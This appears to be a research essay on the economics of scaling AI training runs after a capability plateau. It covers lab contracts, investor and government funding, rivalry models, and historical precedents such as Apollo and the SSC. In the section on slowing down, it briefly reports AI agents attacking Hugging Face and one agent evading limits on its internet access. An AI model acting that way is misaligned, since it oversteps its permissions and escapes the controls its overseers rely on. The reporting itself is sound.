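| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029, about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity |
| Google | $111 billion | due regardless of use |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036, due regardless of use |
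| Nscale and Lambda | up to $86 billion | Nvidia chips, through 2033 and 2034 |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | due regardless of use |

The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that Anthropic has to book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use. It also doesn't know at that point how good its next models will be. If its runs plateaued in 2028, compute it ordered in 2026 would keep arriving, and it would have to pay for most of it. Reuters found that about 80% of the $518 billion in commitments in an earlier draft of the prospectus was non-cancellable or due regardless of use.

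These contracts are large enough for a $10 billion run. Anthropic has committed to between $116 billion and $138 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030, roughly three times its annualized spending in the third quarter of 2026. The range depends on whether the $447.5 billion includes the $69.8 billion due in the first year, which press accounts don't make clear. Tom's Hardware gets a similar figure, about $103 billion a year, for the five largest deals alone once the suppliers have delivered everything. If a tenth of the compute went to final runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic could do a $12–14 billion run every year without new contracts.

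Anthropic's contracted compute could not support a $1 trillion run, even if the company stopped doing everything else. Nine months of all that compute comes to about $90–100 billion, and Anthropic could not serve customers during that time. The chips are also of four kinds, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so using them all for a single run would be very hard. Anthropic's entire $895.4 billion, spread over nearly two decades, is less than the cost of the computing time for one $1 trillion run. With the extra $150–175 billion, the total would be just about enough.

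Still, a lab that has already committed to buying compute might do a larger run than it would choose to pay for from scratch. Since it owes the money either way, the run costs it only the revenue the compute could have earned from inference. If a plateau left customers unwilling to buy more inference, that revenue would be almost nothing, and the lab might try a $50 billion run because the chips would otherwise sit idle.

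The lab could also rent out its spare capacity. SpaceXAI's Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude, yet SpaceXAI is renting Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of compute instead of using it for its own training. We don't know how SpaceXAI reached that decision, but the deal shows that a rival's inference and research can use a lot of chips. After an industry-wide plateau, fewer rivals would be looking for chips.

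The suppliers' commitments are less firm. Anthropic warns that it might not get all of its contracted capacity if its partners can't raise the money to buy chips, and some agreements are conditional. So if lenders lost faith in AI, Anthropic might not get some of the compute it had promised to pay for.

### How long can the money keep growing?

Nesov argued in *Slowdown After 2028* that funding can't keep growing at its current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. At first, rich companies can pay for larger training systems with profits from their other businesses. But the $770 billion system that his trend implies for 2030 would cost slightly more than the four largest spenders' total planned investment for 2026. From then on, companies have to pay for each new system with money earned from AI.

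Nesov wrote this in 2025. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier. At Nesov's ratios, compute worth $116–138 billion a year needs roughly half a trillion dollars of equipment, or less if the price includes a large profit for the suppliers. That equipment will be spread across many sites and uses, so it isn't one training system. But investors are already committing sums close to those Nesov thought would need a breakthrough, because revenue has grown so fast. This is what we would expect from his argument if the commercial success were on its way.

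On Nesov's figures, the system for a $10 billion run arrives in about 2028, just before the next increase has to pay for itself. A plateau at $10 billion would therefore give investors bad news about larger runs when they most needed reassurance.

If labs stopped scaling, the effects might take years to appear. One commenter on Nesov's piece expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because labs take time to learn to use the compute they have. The same commenter guessed, with low confidence, that a complete freeze on compute and hiring would take two or three years to halve the rate of algorithmic progress. If that's right, a lab could hold its runs at $10 billion for a couple of years and lose little progress, which would make it even harder to persuade investors to fund a $1 trillion run immediately.

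Chip production would also limit a trillion-dollar run. Another commenter estimated in 2025 that AI used only 5–10% of TSMC's most advanced production. Taking over the rest would allow a 10- to 20-fold expansion, but would leave none of it for phones or any other use. Going from a $10 billion run to a $1 trillion one at constant prices would need a hundredfold expansion. The backers would have to pay for new factories too, and their owners would want to know who would buy the chips after the run.

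### Would a government pay where investors would not?

A large government could afford the computing time. The United States produces around $30 trillion a year, so a $1 trillion run would take a little over 3% of one year's output, and 1% would buy a run of about $300 billion. The equipment would be much harder to afford. At Nesov's ratio, it would cost half a year of American output, or 10% of output every year for five years. Stretching the run to a full year would cut the equipment bill to $4–5 trillion, which is still about 3% of output a year over the same five years.

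So far, government-backed money has gone to companies that private investors were already funding. MGX, a state-backed technology investor from the United Arab Emirates, took part in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026 and its $65 billion round in May. Anthropic was growing fast and many others were investing too, so MGX's investments are weak evidence of what a government would do once everyone else had stopped. In November 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, dismissed worries about AI financing, telling CNBC that there was plenty of capital and that if a company got into trouble, other companies with "really, really big" pockets might step in. He was talking about rescues by private companies, in an industry whose models were still improving.

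Whether a government should step in depends on the kind of plateau. If larger models kept getting more useful but competition had pushed prices too low for any lab to profit, public money would make sense. A government doesn't need to sell the model, so it can count benefits to its citizens, hospitals or army that a lab could never charge for. If the models themselves had stopped getting more useful, the government would see the same poor results as investors and have no better way to predict a threshold.

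In the earlier invented example, a lab that could collect only a tenth of the prize would not buy any of the larger runs. A government that counted the whole prize would stop at $100 billion, or at $32 billion once the plateau had lowered the odds. A government could therefore justify funding some runs that investors would not, but on these numbers it would not fund a $1 trillion run. A careful government would also count the harm that a successful run might do, which would make the runs less attractive.

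A government could help without buying the run itself, by guaranteeing the lab's debt. If the guarantee lowered the interest rate from 8.5% to 4%, annual interest on a $1 trillion loan would fall from $85 billion to $40 billion. The run would be just as likely to fail, but taxpayers would bear the loss instead of lenders, so the government would presumably want control over the model, its security and who could use it.

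A government would also have cheaper options. With $1 trillion it could pay for about 25 years of Anthropic's compute at the 2026 rate, or fund many labs to look for the better methods needed to get past a plateau. It could also wait a few years, until the same run cost a small fraction of that. To pay for the run now, it would have to believe both that the threshold existed and that reaching it late would be unacceptable.

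## How do rivalry, belief and outside pressure change the decision?

A lab might fund a $1 trillion run that it expects to lose money on, to stop a rival from succeeding first. If the winner takes the loser's customers, the lab may expect to lose even more money by not doing the run.

### Two labs and one threshold

Suppose two equally good labs, A and B, have both plateaued at $10 billion, and each can buy a $300 billion run (the numbers are invented again). A run of this size has a 5% chance of reaching a capability worth $10 trillion to a lab that has it alone. The threshold is the same for both labs, so if both buy the run, they succeed or fail together. If they succeed, each gets $5 trillion. A lab that doesn't buy the run loses its whole business if its rival succeeds. That business is worth $2 trillion, about Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading.

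The table gives each lab's average result, compared with what it would have if neither ran.

| | B holds | B runs |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | A: $0; B: $0 | A: −$100 billion; B: +$200 billion |
| A runs | A: +$200 billion; B: −$100 billion | A: −$50 billion; B: −$50 billion |

A does better by running, whatever B does. If B holds, A expects to gain $200 billion instead of nothing. If B runs, A expects to lose $50 billion instead of $100 billion. B is in the same position, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both run and expect to lose $50 billion each, though both would be better off if both held.

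It arises only in a narrow range of odds. Let p be the chance of success, c the cost of the run, S each lab's share if both win, and L what a lab loses if only its rival wins. A lab should answer a running rival by running too when:

p × (S + L) > c

Both labs would have been better off holding when p × S is less than c. For the $300 billion run, both conditions are true when p is between 4.3% and 6%. Above 6%, the run pays even if both labs buy it. Between 3% and 4.3%, one lab would do the run and the other would do better to stay out. Below 3%, neither lab would do it.

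For a $1 trillion run with the same prizes, the dilemma arises only if the chance of success is between 14.3% and 20%, and below 10% neither lab goes ahead. The lab in the earlier example put the chance of a threshold anywhere up to $1 trillion at 10% before the plateau and 2.7% after it.

Fear of losing to a rival adds little here because a company's shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. At a probability of 2.7%, avoiding a $2 trillion loss justifies only $54 billion of extra spending. Having to share the prize matters more, so on these numbers a lab is less willing to start a training run if it expects its rival to start one too.

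Rivalry could have a much larger effect on the date of a run. A lab without rivals could wait three years for the cost of the $1 trillion run to fall below $14 billion. With a rival, each lab wants to go just before the other, so the date gets earlier until the cost reaches the most that either would pay to be first. If being first means a 2.7% chance of winning $10 trillion and avoiding a $2 trillion loss, that maximum is $324 billion. At the rates used earlier, the cost of the $1 trillion run would fall to that amount after about nine months. The lab that went first would pay more than 20 times as much as a lab without rivals.

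### What research on races adds

Economists have studied races to develop new technology since at least 1979. In some of their models firms rush to be first, and in others firms that fall behind become discouraged. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Competition can therefore make labs hurry without making them spend more in total.

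Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans*, gets a much stronger result from a model of people competing for top salaries, which he also applies to AI companies. If income rises exponentially with skill, each additional bit of skill is worth more than the last. In his simplest version, skill grows with the logarithm of spending, so income is proportional to spending raised to some power. A firm has a best amount to spend if that power is below 1, but should spend everything it can borrow if the power is above 1.

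Kuhle also finds that people overinvest when part of their income comes from beating others. If half the benefit of better skills comes at competitors' expense, each person gains twice as much as the whole group does. He compares this with Google, which had a cash flow of $165 billion in 2025 and planned to invest $185 billion in AI in 2026.

The analogy fits a boom better than a plateau. If income grew as spending to the power 1.1, a hundredfold increase in spending would multiply income by about 158, and a firm would want to keep spending more. On a revenue plateau the power might be 0.1, and the same increase would multiply income by only 1.6. Firms would still compete for customers, but that competition could no longer push them to their borrowing limits.

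### When losing means more than losing money

Some lab leaders may see much more at stake than the value of their companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that key decision-makers appear to believe that whoever wins the race to artificial general intelligence will decide humanity's fate. Someone who believes this might consider losing the race far worse than losing $2 trillion.

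Suppose labs A and B can each buy a $1 trillion run with an 8% chance of success. Each lab's leader values success at $10 trillion and counts a success by the rival alone as a $10 trillion loss. If both labs run, assume they succeed or fail together and split the value. A lab that runs alone loses $200 billion on average, while a lab that holds off as its rival runs loses $800 billion on average by its leader's reckoning. If both run, each loses $600 billion on average. A should therefore hold off if it expects B to do so, but run if it expects B to run. The two labs could waste $2 trillion between them because each expected the other to go ahead, even though neither wanted to run alone.

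Once the plateau has lowered the chance to 2.7%, a leader could justify answering a rival's $1 trillion run only by counting defeat as a loss of about $32 trillion, more than a quarter of the world's annual output. Someone who thinks the future of humanity is at stake might accept that figure, but would still need money from people who don't accept it.

### What executives say and what they buy

On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), an analyst asked whether the industry would soon have built too much, and whether it was close to a limit in improving its models. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, replied, "The risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting." He said Google could use any excess infrastructure elsewhere in the company.

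This is a good reason to build data centres, but it doesn't apply to a training run. Google can use spare chips for Search or rent them to cloud customers, but it can't recover the computing time used on a failed run. Pichai said that a few efforts would scale up, but he didn't promise that larger models would work, and he said that other improvements were driving constant progress however those efforts turned out.

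Google's investment has paid off so far. Two years later, Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Alphabet's revenue had grown 24% in a year and its cloud revenue 82%. But models were improving throughout those two years, so this doesn't show what he would do if progress plateaued.

In a September 2025 podcast interview, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate but that building too slowly was the greater risk (Lazarus, 2025, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*). He worried that superintelligence might be possible in three years while Meta was planning its construction around five. He fears being late to something he expects to work, which doesn't show that he would keep spending after it had stopped working.

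Zuckerberg has also described committing the money before he had results. He told the podcast Cheeky Pint in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that in late 2025, when Meta prepared to "write this check" for $100 billion or $200 billion, it was excited about its progress but hadn't yet seen the models. When he asked Alexandr Wang, his chief AI officer, whether it would work, Wang said it was "not clear at all", according to NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work*. Witman (2026) reported in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, warned Wang several times that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

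The $100–200 billion was an off-the-cuff figure, but Meta's actual capital spending was $72.2 billion in 2025, and the company expects to spend up to $145 billion in 2026. At Nesov's ratio, $145 billion would almost pay for the system behind one $10 billion run, but Meta also needs some of that money to run Facebook, Instagram and its AI assistant. The bet was on chips and buildings for many purposes, so it shows that Zuckerberg will take a very large financial risk on AI in general, but it is much weaker evidence that he would put all the money into one run.

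Labs often train on only part of their chips. In a 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman estimated that xAI trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips when its cluster had between 100,000 and 200,000. Edelman also thought OpenAI had clusters far larger than any it had trained on. Labs could have kept training compute growing fivefold a year for at least another couple of years by using whole clusters, but Edelman didn't expect them to. A longer run would delay the months of work it takes to turn a model into a product.

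### Founders who can't be outvoted

A founder can keep acting on a belief after poor results only by staying in charge. Zuckerberg owns 13.4% of Meta but has 60.6% of the votes, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026). He can overrule all other shareholders combined, much as Anthropic's founders can on most matters.

His control also limited how much Meta could raise. Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*, reports that Meta could have sold about $700 billion of shares before he lost his majority, which would not cover the computing time for one $1 trillion run. A committee of directors said he would not support a large share sale that cut his voting power. So although he had warned about the dangers of building too slowly, he wasn't willing to give up control of the company to build faster.

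To get around the problem, Meta announced in October 2026 that it plans to have a new class of non-voting shares that it can sell from January 2027 to pay for AI. Ordinary shareholders didn't vote on the change, because Zuckerberg could approve it alone, according to Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026).

Meta can now raise any amount by selling shares without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, provided investors will buy them. Its stock fell 8% when it reported its lowest free cash flow in years, though in mid-October it was still up more than 12% for 2026. But at $145 billion a year, Meta would need about a century to buy the $15 trillion of equipment for a $1 trillion run.

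### Recruiting, prestige and admitting failure

Big computing budgets help labs hire. Zuckerberg says that having the most compute per researcher attracts top people, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'*. Meta's new nonvoting shares could also help it hire, because it can pay AI stars with them, as Hoffman (2026) points out in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*.

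A giant run might make recruiting harder, because while it lasts it takes chips away from everyone who isn't working on it, so compute per researcher goes down. A lab that wanted to impress recruits would do better to buy the machines and let researchers share them. The largest run in the world might bring some prestige, but xAI and Meta found that a very large model doesn't impress people for long if smaller ones match it.

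A leader who has spent years promising that scale will work may also find it hard to admit that it hasn't. Zuckerberg's record is mixed. He spent tens of billions of dollars on the metaverse, a virtual world that few people wanted to use. But when the Llama 4 models got a lukewarm reception in April 2025, he asked Wang for advice almost immediately. He told Cheeky Pint that Meta was unhappy with its direction, and rebuilt the AI team from scratch.

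He changed the people and the approach, but he also nearly doubled the company's capital spending. That made sense because rivals had better models, so Meta knew they were possible. A leader who blames his own team for a plateau may spend more on a new team. But it would be much harder to believe the team was at fault if every lab had hit the same plateau.

### Labs that didn't do what theory predicted

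Forecasts of a race often assume that somebody will take the fastest route to advanced AI if it is open. In *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo wrote that for three years he had believed at least one lab would take that route "with gusto", but "now I see that is wrong". He blamed the planning fallacy (underestimating how long things take) and a mistaken belief that markets are efficient, by which he seems to have meant that someone will seize any opportunity that is valuable enough.

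Cotra made a similar point in the same dialogue about a forecaster she called Carl, presumably Carl Shulman. She said he had been right more often than anyone else she disagreed with, but he tended to expect people to pursue the best option aggressively. She also said he had stayed surprised for longer than she had that people weren't investing more in AI.

Both were writing in 2023. Investors have become far bolder since then and now seem eager to fund data centres. But the largest runs still seem to take only a small part of labs' compute, so Kokotajlo's correction holds up better for single runs than for total investment. Labs have other uses for their chips, customers to serve and products to release. They don't seem to have put everything into one run even while larger models were helping, so a forecast that they would do so on a plateau needs a stronger argument than the claim that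 some lab will.

Kokotajlo thought the mistake pushed his forecast back by only a few years. But if smaller runs had plateaued, a delay of a few years would make the $1 trillion run far cheaper.

### How confidence runs out

In the 2025 interview, Zuckerberg compared the AI boom to the railways and the dot-com bubble, in which companies failed because of too much debt or weak demand but left valuable assets behind. He said AI might avoid a collapse if models kept improving every year and demand kept growing. A plateau would end the yearly improvement and probably slow the growth in demand. Zuckerberg said Meta would survive, but that OpenAI and Anthropic need to keep raising money, and whether they can is partly outside their control.

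Losing a few backers can stop a project that needs many. Suppose a $1 trillion run needs ten large backers, and each has a 90% chance of staying until the end. If they decide independently, all ten stay only 35% of the time. In practice they'd watch each other, becoming more nervous when one leaves and more confident when one commits. Confidence may therefore hold for a long time and then disappear quickly.

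Researchers can leave too. Sutskever left OpenAI to work on other methods before pretraining had clearly disappointed anyone. TechRepublic reports that Zuckerberg thinks researchers came to Meta for the chance to start from scratch, as well as for compute. A lab that has spent years on one approach can't offer that fresh start, and after a plateau its best people may decide that the interesting work is elsewhere. Each departure would make the next large run harder to carry out, and investors would learn something about what insiders expected from it.

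### Slowing down without a plateau

Labs slowed some of their training in 2026 for reasons unrelated to returns. OpenAI announced in August that, after its agents attacked the AI site Hugging Face, it had paused part of its RL training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic paused its riskier RL training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent evaded limits on its internet access.

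The same month, Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

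*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether rivals could slow down without a government making them. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance, and each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. If the leading AI model gets too far ahead of safety research, the firms risk a disaster that ends both their profits. They race when this risk is low, can sustain a slower pace when it is high, and may do either in between. Restraint is harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds.

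Development costs nothing in this model, so it can't show whether firms would overspend. It does suggest how a plateau might affect a pause. If the yearly risk of disaster is constant once models outrun safety, two equal firms at the safety limit earn at least as much by keeping pace with safety as by racing when that risk is at least:

(1 − g) × (α − β)

Here g is how fast safety advances compared with a firm at full speed, α is how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's capability lowers it. If g is 0.5 and the difference between α and β is 0.04, the risk has to be at least 2% a year to give both firms a reason to want an agreement. If a plateau cuts the difference to 0.01, that threshold falls to 0.5% a year, though one firm might still gain by breaking the agreement.

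Local opposition to new data centres can also slow scaling, and it would matter more as runs grew. The equipment for a $1 trillion run would need over 300 sites like Abilene, and residents could delay many of them.

An outsider who saw the largest runs stop growing would therefore have to find out why before calling it a plateau. A lab whose larger runs had disappointed would also give up little by pausing for safety, and might prefer to cite safety as its reason for stopping.

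### Once everyone can see the plateau

A lab that has stalled while its rivals advance has good reason to spend more, because their progress shows that something better is possible. If every lab has stalled, none of them has that evidence. A rival also seems less likely to be about to cross a threshold, which weakens the fear that drives the two-lab game.

Fudenberg and Koh are right to worry about hidden capabilities, since a lab could still miss a new training method that a rival kept secret for months. But nobody could secretly build 400 gigawatts of data centres, so a lab could wait until it saw a rival start building. If the lab's costs kept falling at the earlier rates, a matching run one year later would cost about a quarter as much. That run might come too late if the first lab succeeded, but the risk is small when success is unlikely.

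A lab may also have fewer rivals. *Power Couple?* (2026) models two AI developers that choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. If the market is too small, only one can survive. The survivor could expect to keep more of any prize. A dominant developer also has stronger incentives to expand its computing, according to the paper. In the earlier example, though, even a lab that kept the whole $10 trillion would pay no more than $270 billion for a 2.7% chance at it.

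Some labs would probably keep scaling past the point where returns justified it, because their founders believed in scaling and controlled the company. A founder with a majority of the votes, plenty of cash and chips already under contract could try a $30 billion run, or perhaps a $100 billion one. To reach $1 trillion, the founder would need outside investors to become more confident while the results were getting worse.

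Rivalry between governments might lead to a $1 trillion run where rivalry between companies couldn't. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government could lose more than the value of a company, and it can raise money from people who don't share its beliefs. In the two-lab game, a government would buy the $1 trillion run at a 2.7% chance of success if it thought a rival was about to do the same and that losing would cost it $32 trillion, slightly more than the United States produces in a year.

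## What do earlier projects with fast-rising costs show?

The United States has twice paid for a crash programme because it feared a rival state: the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and Apollo, which landed people on the Moon. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, estimates that the Manhattan Project cost $22 billion over five years and Apollo $98 billion over 14, both in 2008 dollars. Each cost about 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year, which would be around $120 billion in today's American economy. At that rate of spending, it would take more than eight years to pay for the computing time for a $1 trillion run, and 125 years to pay for $15 trillion of equipment.

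### Two races and what followed them

In 1942 the Army expected the Manhattan Project to cost about $148 million over three years. By 1946 it had cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much, before adjusting for inflation. Congress didn't object, because hardly anyone there knew what the money was for. In February 1944 its leaders in effect agreed to give the War Department as much money as it wanted.

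But the physicists had good evidence before the government spent large sums. In December 1942, the month in which President Roosevelt gave final approval to build a bomb, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor and showed that a chain reaction could sustain itself. The experiment cost a tiny fraction of the whole project. The main remaining doubt was how to produce enough fuel, so the Army built plants for both enriched uranium and plutonium. A lab that bought a $1 trillion run after a plateau would be spending the money without a similar small experiment to show that further scaling could work.

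The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the total at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars, including buildings, salaries and overhead. In *A new accounting for Apollo*, Dreier calculates that the same share of GDP would have been $641 billion in 2019, about 3% of that year's output. Today it would be roughly $900 billion. So the United States has already paid for a project about as large, relative to its economy, as the computing time of a $1 trillion run, though it spread the cost over 14 years.

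NASA also ran cheaper tests before landing astronauts on the Moon. It knew so little about the surface that some scientists worried astronauts would sink into it. According to Dreier's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (2026), NASA launched 21 robotic missions in seven years to find out, which cost about $12 billion in today's money, or 4% of what it spent on Apollo.

Apollo's funding rose tenfold in its first few years and peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. A government panel then proposed going on to Mars for $54–78 billion over the 1970s, two to three times what Apollo cost. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions, reports that even supporters of human spaceflight in Congress found the idea unacceptable. In 1970 President Nixon said that space spending had to take its place "within a rigorous system of national priorities". *Lessons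 from the Past* (Logsdon, 2018) describes this as a new doctrine that made space one normal government activity among many. In its 1973 budget proposal, NASA stated briefly that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no more money.

Congress therefore refused a two- or threefold increase right after the Moon landing, one of the most admired technical successes in history. The Soviet Union had lost the race, and Mars offered no comparable victory. Congress had funded one very expensive step out of fear of a rival, but that didn't make it willing to fund the next.

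A perceived emergency may not be enough to secure large government funding. President Carter called the energy crisis of the 1970s the "moral equivalent of war", yet federal spending on energy technology peaked at 0.1% of GDP and fell through the 1980s. The Congressional Research Service points to two differences from the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. Those projects each had a single, clear goal, whereas energy research had several that sometimes conflicted. The government was also the customer for bombs and Moon rockets, but new energy technology had to sell on the market. A lab asking for state money after a plateau would have trouble offering a single, clear goal, because it couldn't say which capability the larger run would produce.

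### Two colliders and a guarantee

Particle physicists build accelerators to collide particles at ever higher energies, and each new machine tends to cost much more than the last. The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), which the United States began building in Texas, would have had more than 20 times the energy of the Tevatron, then the most powerful American accelerator. It also turned out to be nearly 20 times as expensive, according to *A bridge too far* (Riordan, 2016).

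Physicists had an extraordinary argument for taking such a large step. Wulzer (2019), in *Behind the Standard Model*, calls it a "no-lose theorem". The theory of the time described how particles called W bosons scatter off one another. The strength of that scattering grew with the square of the energy, so at high enough energy the theory had to stop working unless some new particle or force intervened. The limit was:

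E < 4π × 246 GeV ≈ 3 TeV

Physicists measure collision energy in GeV and TeV, which are billions and trillions of electronvolts. A collider that could explore this range was certain to find something, even if every specific guess was wrong.

An earlier theorem of this kind kept physicists searching for the top quark, a heavy particle, through a run of failures. Most of them had expected it to be much lighter than it is, and searches at several colliders found nothing. Wulzer says that nobody considered giving up, because the theorem showed that the top quark, or something else in its place, had to appear below a certain energy. An AI lab on a plateau would also be requesting a bigger machine after repeated disappointments, but without proof that the search would end. A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but not the scale by which the next ability must appear.

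The guarantee didn't save the SSC. Speakers at an American Physical Society meeting recalled that its estimated cost rose from $5.9 billion in 1989 to nearly $11 billion in 1993. *Federal Research* (1993), testimony from Congress's auditors at GAO, put the total above $11 billion and estimated that yearly limits on funding would add $1.6–2.4 billion by stretching out construction. Congress cancelled the project that October, after more than $2 billion had been spent, including money from Texas, according to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993). The country could easily have afforded the full $11 billion, which was about 0.16% of one year's GDP and would have been spent over a decade or so.

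Finding others to help pay was a bigger problem. The Reagan administration had promoted the SSC as a way to restore American leadership in physics, which made it awkward to ask other countries for money. In 1993 officials drafted a letter asking Japan for $1 billion but never sent it. The president's advisers opposed the request because they wanted Japanese help with other things, such as aid to Russia. The Cold War had just ended, members of Congress were looking for savings, and the SSC had rising costs and no large foreign partner.

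CERN, the European physics laboratory, finished its own machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In 1996 it expected to pay 2.8 billion Swiss francs, then worth $2.3 billion, but by 2009 CERN's cost had risen to over 4.3 billion francs. Including labour and equipment that participating countries contributed, the total was close to $10 billion. CERN built the LHC in an existing tunnel, with the backing of more than 20 countries. Their representatives dealt with a large overrun in 2001 within CERN's council, so the laboratory never faced an annual vote on whether to continue. In 2012 its physicists found the Higgs boson, the particle that the theorem had predicted in some form, while the machine was running at about half the energy it was designed for.

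People who know both projects disagree about why CERN finished its collider and the US didn't finish the SSC. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, considers the two projects similar bets made under similar pressure, and credits CERN's willingness to see its project through. CERN cut about 800 permanent jobs to absorb the cost. Riordan thinks the SSC was simply too large for one country's physicists to manage and defend. He argues that a collider of half the energy, or a billion-dollar extension of an existing laboratory, would probably have survived and found the Higgs boson years earlier. Either explanation is hard to test with only two projects, and the explanations overlap, since it's easier to stay committed when the bill is smaller and other countries share it.

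In Riordan's account, though, the Americans were drawn towards a machine that Congress wouldn't keep paying for because they wanted to stay ahead of Europe, and a smaller SSC would have been too close to what CERN could eventually achieve.

Wulzer writes that no useful guarantee remains now that the Higgs boson has been found. CERN now wants to build the Future Circular Collider, a ring about 91 kilometres around. Its first phase would cost 15 billion Swiss francs ($19 billion), according to Swissinfo's *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* That is roughly twice the LHC's total cost, before adjusting for inflation. CERN hopes that member states will pay half and the European Union €3 billion. Private donors have promised €860 million. That leaves a gap of about 4 billion francs, and CERN has prepared a reduced version that would cost 15% less.

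CERN (2026) made this collider its preferred next project in May but postponed the decision on building it to 2028. In late October, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) still predicted difficult negotiations over the money. CERN may still get the money, which would be good evidence that backers will fund a twofold increase in cost without a promised discovery, but not that they would fund a hundredfold increase.

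### When each step has to earn money

Chip factories are the precedent that best supports expecting spending to keep rising. By an industry rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years. Manufacturers kept paying because each generation of chips sold well enough to finance the next, and because engineers could usually predict years ahead roughly how many more transistors a new process would fit on the same area of silicon.

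Even so, most companies dropped out. About two dozen made leading-edge chips around 2000, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now compete to make the most advanced processors. GlobalFoundries, an American manufacturer, abandoned its next generation of chip technology in 2018 because too few customers would have paid for it. The technology kept advancing even as many companies decided that their own next step wasn't worth the money. Under Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory takes about 27 years to rise a hundredfold, whereas training costs would rise that much in four or five years if recent trends continued.

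In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars, much of it borrowed, on optical fibre and other equipment before the revenue arrived. Internet traffic was roughly doubling each year, but many people repeated the claim that it was doubling every hundred days, or growing about 12-fold a year. Better optical equipment also let companies send far more data down each fibre, so they needed less of the fibre they had just laid. Investors stopped lending, and in 2002 Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest builders, went bankrupt.

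This is evidence that private investors will sometimes fund an enormous expansion ahead of demand. But they did so while usage was rising every year, and they stopped once growth fell short of their expectations. A lab whose revenue had plateaued would be asking for money after growth had already fallen short.

The drug industry has kept funding research through a long decline in what it gets for the money. According to *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research has halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall after inflation. Scannell, in a later essay for the OECD, estimates the fall at roughly a hundredfold up to 2010, even though research tools became vastly cheaper. DNA sequencing, for example, improved even faster than computer chips. The decline is nicknamed Eroom's law, which is Moore's law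 (the steady improvement of chips) with "Moore" spelled backwards.

The drug industry has kept spending for 60 years while getting fewer and fewer drugs per dollar. This is the closest parallel to labs scaling through a plateau, but drug companies care about revenue per dollar, not the number of drugs. A patent lets them charge high prices for a successful drug for years, and a treatment for one disease keeps its customers when somebody cures another. A slightly better AI model, however, has to compete with every other model, including the lab's own previous one.

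Drug companies also spread their money over many candidates and drop most of them before the largest trials. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) puts the cost of a new drug above $3.5 billion, including the cost of failures. No single decision in the industry is comparable to a $1 trillion run. If output per dollar halves every nine years, the cost of a drug rises by 8% a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would take 60 years to rise from $10 billion to $1 trillion. Drug output per dollar has also stabilized recently, although it's unclear whether that will last.

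### What went with continued funding

| Project | Revenue from the previous step | Rival state | Definite prediction | Many payers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | no | yes | yes | no | completed |
| Apollo | no | yes | yes | no | completed, then ended |
| Mars after Apollo | no | no longer | yes | no | rejected |
| SSC | no | weakly | yes | no | cancelled |
| LHC | no | no | yes | yes | completed |
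| Chip factories | yes | mostly no | yes | yes | continued, with fewer companies |
| Telecommunications | yes, but too little | no | no | yes | collapsed |
| Drug development | yes | no | no | yes | continued |

A definite prediction here means that engineers or physicists had good reasons to expect a particular result from the next step, or at least some result. Having such a prediction seems to help a great deal, but it wasn't enough for the SSC or for Mars. Each project that continued also had a rival state to compete with, revenue, or others to share the cost. Many investors and real revenue didn't save the telecommunications companies, because they had borrowed against growth that never came.

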